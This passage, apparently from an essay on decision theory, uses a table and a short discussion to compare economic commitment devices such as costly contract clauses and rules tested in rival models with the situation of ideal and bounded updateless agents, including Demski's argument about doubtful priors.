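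The table gives a judgement of how well each type of economic model applies to updateless agents. Any source named in the last column supports the point about updateless agents, but the comparison with economics is an inference.

| Economic model | Ideal updateless agent | Bounded updateless agent | Published support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation bias | Fits if others predict the agent | Fits if others predict the agent | None for the comparison |
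| Minimum saving | Does not fit | Fits if its goals may drift | Macé and colleagues on drifting preferences |
| Cap on actions | Not needed | Fits if it doubts its successor | Demski and Garrabrant also make the link to principal–agent problems |
| Penalties and reputation | Not needed, by assumption | Fit if it may fail to comply | Demski and colleagues on the assumptions behind self-trust |
| Costly clauses | Not needed | Fits closely | Demski and colleagues on why full policies are infeasible |
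| Rules tested in rival models | Not needed if its prior is sound | Fits closely | Demski on doubtful priors |

Costly clauses and tests in rival models carry over best to updateless agents, because they require no conflict between the agent's stages and no outside enforcer. They don't solve the problem of a doubtful prior, since the agent still has to decide which clauses are worth writing and which models are worth testing. Demski's critic would call these methods approximations to an ideal that more computing power could bring closer. Demski rejects that description, because more computing power would not tell the agent which prior it should start with.
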